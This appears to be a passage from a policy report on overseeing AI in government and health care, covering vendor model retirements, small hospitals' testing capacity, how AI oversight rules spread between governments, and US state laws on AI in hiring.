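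Many agencies buy through an integrator, a company that builds a service on someone else's model, and the integrator may have little control over when that model is retired. On 30 September Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. That gave them 61 days, but an agency whose integrator passed on the news late would have had fewer. Zava points out that OpenAI had scheduled its Evals tools, which customers can use to test models, to close on the same day. A team that relied on those tools would have had to rebuild its tests at the time it needed them.

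The vendor decides what counts as a change for the worse, at least at first. If an update improves a model's average score but makes it worse at reading handwritten forms, the vendor may see nothing to report, and an agency that processes such forms will discover the problem only through its own tests. The clause also leaves out systems that don't use a language model, such as a sepsis alert or a child-welfare score. And a town or small hospital that copies the clause will lack GSA's bargaining power, which is a large part of why vendors accept such terms.

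### Organisations too small to test alone

All these arrangements leave some testing to the organisation that uses the system, and many organisations have nobody to do it. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the supplier of their electronic health records. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have tested if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger hospital groups or built their own models, so those that relied most on vendors' assurances were among the least likely to check them.

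Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the survey doesn't show how good their tests were. A federal brief on the 2024 survey reported higher figures, with 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. If the increase reflects real improvement, much of the remaining problem is at small and independent hospitals, which were also less likely to use the tools.

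Much of the work needs doing only once, so sharing it is more promising than telling these hospitals to hire data scientists, which isn't realistic. As an invented example, suppose it takes 300 hours to design a test, write the code and agree what counts as a correct answer, and another 40 hours at each hospital to extract records and check them. A hospital working alone would spend 340 hours, but if ten hospitals shared the design, each would spend 70. The 40 hours of local work would stay the same for each hospital, however many joined.

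Sharing results also helps a hospital that has too few patients for a precise test. It can combine its own figure with the average for similar hospitals:

best estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × regional average, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

As in the formula for I², τ is the spread of true results between hospitals and s is the sampling error in the hospital's own result. With the spread found for Epic's first sepsis model (0.06) and the sampling error of a test with a few dozen cases (0.05), w is 0.59. A hospital that measured an AUROC of 0.75 in a region that averages 0.65 should expect its true AUROC to be about 0.71. Its own result gets more weight as it collects more cases. The method assumes that the hospital resembles the others, so a children's hospital in a region of general hospitals shouldn't use it. It also requires the regional service to report each hospital's result separately,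 because a pooled figure can hide a bad result at one hospital.

Some forms of shared testing already exist, and others have serious backers. In a 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. These could test a product on patients from several places before hospitals bought it, which would be much better than testing at three sites chosen by the vendor. But the organisations best equipped to run them are large academic centres, whose patients and records may be very different from those of a rural hospital. Since 2023, the EU has paid for testing facilities in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. They mainly serve companies developing products, so they strengthen the provider's evidence but are less useful to a town that has already bought a product.

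Local governments have made more progress with shared paperwork. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, gives its members a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete, along with model policies and contract terms. A town with one IT manager can ask vendors much the same questions as a city with an IT department. Someone still has to review the answers and notice problems, such as a vendor having tested its parking chatbot only in English.

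An older American programme comes closer to the help that small organisations need. After 2009 the government funded 62 regional extension centres, which helped more than 100,000 primary care clinicians, many of them in small practices, adopt electronic health records. This shows that a regional service can reach many small practices, though it is easier to persuade them to install federally subsidised software than to test it, and the practices that signed up may have been keener than the rest. A testing service on the same model could send an analyst to each hospital for a week to run the shared code on the hospital's own records, and again after a major update.

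For now, a small organisation without such a service has to be selective. It can rely on outside approval for the security of the data centre, reuse its neighbours' test questions and spend its few spare hours checking the uses that could hurt someone. It can also decline to buy a tool it cannot check.

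## How oversight rules spread between governments

Governments borrow one another's rules as well as test results, often before anyone knows whether the rules work. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, the process by which one government's policy choice affects the choices of others. Its defining feature, according to *Transnational diffusion*, is interdependence. It is not diffusion if two cities each start an AI register after a scandal of their own, without paying attention to each other.

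Rules for overseeing AI have spread much less widely than AI itself. In the OECD survey cited earlier, reported in *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), 35 of 36 governments used AI. Only three (Australia, Canada and Estonia) had a compulsory register, and ten had an optional one. Fourteen countries required a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audited systems afterwards. The United States did not take part, so the count of compulsory registers excludes the American inventory.

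### Four ways a policy can spread

*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) sorts explanations of how policies spread between governments into four mechanisms: learning, competition, coercion and social construction (which the same researchers elsewhere call emulation).

Learning means that a government acts on what a policy achieved at home or in another country. Australia piloted a draft form for assessing the impact of AI uses, and in late 2025 it required agencies to complete an assessment for certain uses. This counts as learning only if the pilot's results influenced the decision.

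When governments compete, they adjust their rules to attract investment or avoid losing it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made this kind of argument about Colorado's new AI law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to fit its rules to "existing compliance regimes", publish an analysis of their cost to businesses and give companies at least a year to comply. The letter shows that businesses were pressing Colorado to resemble other places, but not whether the state did as they asked.

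In coercion, a powerful government or lender threatens penalties or offers aid. The clearest American example works against the spread of AI rules. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, says state AI laws face federal pressure from an executive order of December 2025, a Justice Department task force for AI lawsuits and a White House proposal of March 2026. The EU's AI Act requires member states to name an authority to enforce it, but this is a milder case because those states helped to write the law.

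A government that emulates others adopts a policy because experts and international bodies treat it as normal for a responsible government. The OECD's index could encourage this because it scores countries partly on whether they have a strategy, an oversight body and a transparency instrument. A minister who wants a better score can create all three without changing how any agency uses AI.

Research on economic policy suggests that pure learning is the least common of the four. In the conclusion to a book of such studies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong evidence for competition and emulation, but thought that learning as economics textbooks describe it requires more information than governments can get. Governments have even less to learn from in AI oversight. Only ten of the 36 countries in the OECD survey had measured the effects of any government use of AI, and the effect of a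 rule about AI is even harder to measure.

### Form without function

Similar pressures act on individual organisations. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, ask why organisations in the same field become similar. They identify three kinds of pressure. Any of them can spread a practice that doesn't work. Coercive pressure comes from the law or from a body that the organisation depends on. Under mimetic pressure, a hospital that doesn't know how to oversee AI may copy the committee of one it admires. Normative pressure comes from the professions. For example, a lawyer who has written one company's AI policy may bring much the same text to the next client.

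In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for when an organisation copies the appearance of a successful institution but not what it does. After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission paid for a modern, multimillion-dollar courthouse. It was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws and scored better than almost every other African country on an international assessment, but it averaged a B for its laws and systems and a C for what officials did with them.

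Mimicry persists because it is an easy way to gain legitimacy. If donors and ministers will support an organisation for following international best practice, its staff have little reason to show results. Pritchett and colleagues add that a new institution can break down when it is given work too complex for it, which they call premature load bearing. A city that copied New York's hiring law and gave two inspectors a thousand audits to check would run this risk.

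They accept some copying. An effective vaccine works in any country, so nobody needs to reinvent it. But they write that in services that depend on millions of individual judgements, such as teaching, "much of the wheel must be reinvented, each and every time". Most AI oversight also depends on judgement, although a file format or a numbering system for registers can be copied more easily, like a vaccine.

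The argument is stronger as a warning about mimicry than as a causal finding. Pritchett and colleagues use cases they know well rather than a random sample, and their international data show that many states have gained administrative ability very slowly, without showing that mimicry was the cause.

### How to tell whether one government copied another

Two governments can write similar rules without any contact. For example, any AI register needs a field for the system's name and another for the responsible office. Das and Guha point out that similarities may also result from widely circulated norms, or from the small number of categories available for describing AI. Identifying how a rule spread requires evidence about the relationship between the governments, and that evidence would differ for each mechanism.

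| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learning | Officials studied another government's results before they decided, and left out what had failed there |
| Competition | Cabinet papers or testimony show ministers worrying about a rival's lighter rules |
| Coercion | A legal duty, a lawsuit or a threat to funding came before the change |
| Emulation | The governments shared advisers or followed the same international guidance, and nobody asked about results |

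Shared wording is the best evidence of copying, especially if it includes an odd phrase or a mistake from the original. But it doesn't show why a government copied the text, because that may happen under any of the four mechanisms. Records of technical assistance show who advised whom. Officials can explain why they acted, though they would probably rather say they learned from evidence than admit they followed a fashion.

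In August 2024, Chile's Transparency Council recommended that public bodies publish information about algorithms that could affect people's rights or access to services. Arriagada and Garrido trace the recommendations to the council's joint work with GobLab, the university laboratory behind the Chilean register. That work began with a study in 2021.

Counting adopters can also overstate an idea's appeal. Arriagada and Garrido report 75 active algorithm repositories worldwide, 37 of them American, and attribute the large American share partly to the 2020 executive order that required federal agencies to list their AI uses. Those 37 repositories are therefore much weaker evidence of the idea's appeal than 37 separate decisions would be.

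### A test on 16 registers

Das and Guha looked for signs of diffusion in the fields that registers shared. If governments were adopting the same model in waves, registers that began at about the same time should have more fields in common. The 82 pairs of registers that began within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, on a scale where 1 means identical fields. The other 38 pairs averaged 0.504.

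Das and Guha tested whether chance could explain the gap of 0.036 by shuffling the starting years among the registers and recalculating the gap. They used this method because each of the 16 registers belongs to 15 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one 18.4% of the time (p = 0.184), so chance could easily produce a gap this size.

The registers didn't form clear regional groups either. Chile's and Colombia's forms were the most alike, but the next closest pair, at 0.83, was Mexico's register and the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch. Chile and Colombia may have influenced each other. Arriagada and Garrido, who work at GobLab's university, wrote their report for an international project co-led by a researcher at a Colombian university. This connection doesn't prove that either register borrowed from the other, but it is a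 reason to interview the people who designed them.

A sample of 16 sources can't rule out convergence. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.04, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.11. A test this size would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.10 or more. Two of the sources are collections that cover many countries, so 29 of the 120 pairs don't compare one country's register with another's.

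Even a much larger sample would not fix a problem with the test's design. When a government copies a five-year-old register, the two forms are similar but began years apart, so the test counts them as evidence against convergence. It can detect waves of similar registers, but it can miss direct copying. Das and Guha treat the test as exploratory, and at most it shows that registers have no strong tendency to resemble others of the same age.

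### Canada's impact assessment abroad

Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate decisions about people or businesses, such as whether to grant a benefit. The score from the answers places the system at one of four levels. Departments have more duties at higher levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the results. The directive requiring this took effect in 2019, and the assessment is still compulsory in December 2026.

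Canada published the questionnaire's software code, which made it easy to copy. The US Chief Information Officers Council, a forum for federal technology chiefs, adapted it for American agencies. The American version kept the Canadian project's name in its web address, including the initials of the French title, which is clear evidence of borrowing. But the council copied the questions without the accompanying directive, so a high score gave an agency no new duties. Separate OMB rules now require American agencies to assess the impact of high-impact AI.

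Mexico's government drew on the Canadian tool for a guide it issued in late 2018, a few weeks before a new Mexican president took office and while Canada's directive was still a draft. Uruguay's digital agency, AGESIC, published a questionnaire whose headings closely follow Canada's, covering the system, its algorithm, the decision, the data and measures to reduce harm. Both documents were guidance for officials. There is little public evidence of how often officials completed the American, Mexican or Uruguayan versions, so these cases show that the tool's design spread but not how much it was used.

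Australia's draft assessment has a similar purpose, but that isn't enough to show that it is another copy. The OECD describes it as a way to check AI uses against Australia's own ethics principles. Australian officials may well have read the Canadian questionnaire, but only a shared passage or a statement from one of them would establish that they used it.

### Hiring laws after New York City's

Several states have regulated AI at work since New York City began to require bias audits of hiring software. The table compares the city's law with three later state laws and a bill.

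| Place | Decisions covered | Main duties | Independent audit or assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Hiring and promotion | Publish audit results, notify candidates | Every year | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employment decisions | Avoid discriminatory use of AI, give notice | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Employment and other important decisions | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, keep records, offer human review | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
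| California, SB 947 | Firing and discipline | Have a person check the decision, give written notice | None | Signed in September 2026 |
| New Jersey, A4981 | Employment, monitoring of workers, public benefits | Give notice, provide human oversight, allow challenges | Before use | Discussed in committee in November, no vote |

Rules on AI in employment have spread, as has the duty to tell people about AI, but none of the three state laws includes the independent audit. Illinois put its rules into its existing Human Rights Act, according to AI Law Tracker, so AI bias there falls under ordinary discrimination law. California's law covers people who already have jobs. An employer who relies mainly on AI to dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation (Bot Mutiny, *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings*, 2026).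 Disclosure rules are also spreading to layoffs. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reports that three states now make employers reveal AI's role in them.

New Jersey's bill comes closest to New York City's audit requirement. *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions* (Brodner, 2026) reports that employers would need an independent assessment of decision-making and monitoring systems before using them. New Jersey borders New York City, so the city's requirement may well have influenced the bill, but only the drafters' papers or testimony could confirm it.

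Colorado's first AI law, signed in May 2024, closely followed a bill by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who led a working group of legislators from many states. Maroney's own bill stalled that spring. The Colorado law also used terms found in the EU's AI Act, such as "high-risk" systems and their "deployers". Someone who only listed hiring laws by date could easily conclude, wrongly, that Colorado's law was based on New York's.

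That law never took effect. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that it drew a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and Colorado's own legislature replaced it in May, though federal pressure may have contributed. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new version drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps the duties on disclosure and records.

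The replacement is stricter than New York's law in one respect. In New York, an employer can avoid the audit if its recruiters give a score no more weight than other factors. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that reverse the burden of proof. If a recruiter sees an AI's score or ranking of a candidate before deciding, the state presumes that it influenced the decision (Staney 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). An employer who disagrees needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to reject the score. The Chamber of Commerce had asked Colorado to narrow the presumption. The rule addresses New York's loophole, though it is unknown whether the drafters had that in mind.

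### Dilution or survival

These changes can be read as dilution, with each government keeping the parts that are easy to announce and dropping those that could embarrass someone. The annual assessment in Colorado's first law would have made employers look for bias before anyone complained. Under the new law, someone who loses a job opportunity gets an explanation within 30 days of the decision, but nobody can tell from one applicant's explanation that a tool rejects women twice as often as men. The law firm Proskauer calls the new framework "far narrower". The American copy of Canada's questionnaire was weakened even more, since its score had no consequences.

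The other reading is that rules survive because governments adapt them. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes this view, saying that Colorado's new law shifts attention from the technology to its results. A strict law protects nobody if it never takes effect, and revising a blocked bill can get it passed. California's governor vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in October 2025 and signed a revised one a year later. Weak rules can also become stronger, as Britain's once-voluntary register and Australia's pilot assessment did.

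Both readings fit some of the cases, depending on what the government removed. Moving a rule into an existing anti-discrimination law, as Illinois did, may make it easier to enforce. Removing the only step that measures bias across all applicants is a loss, even if the law could not have passed otherwise. Colorado has kept a different safeguard, requiring proof that human review is genuine, which could be more useful than an annual assessment that employers complete as a formality. That depends on whether the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, asks employers for the proof.
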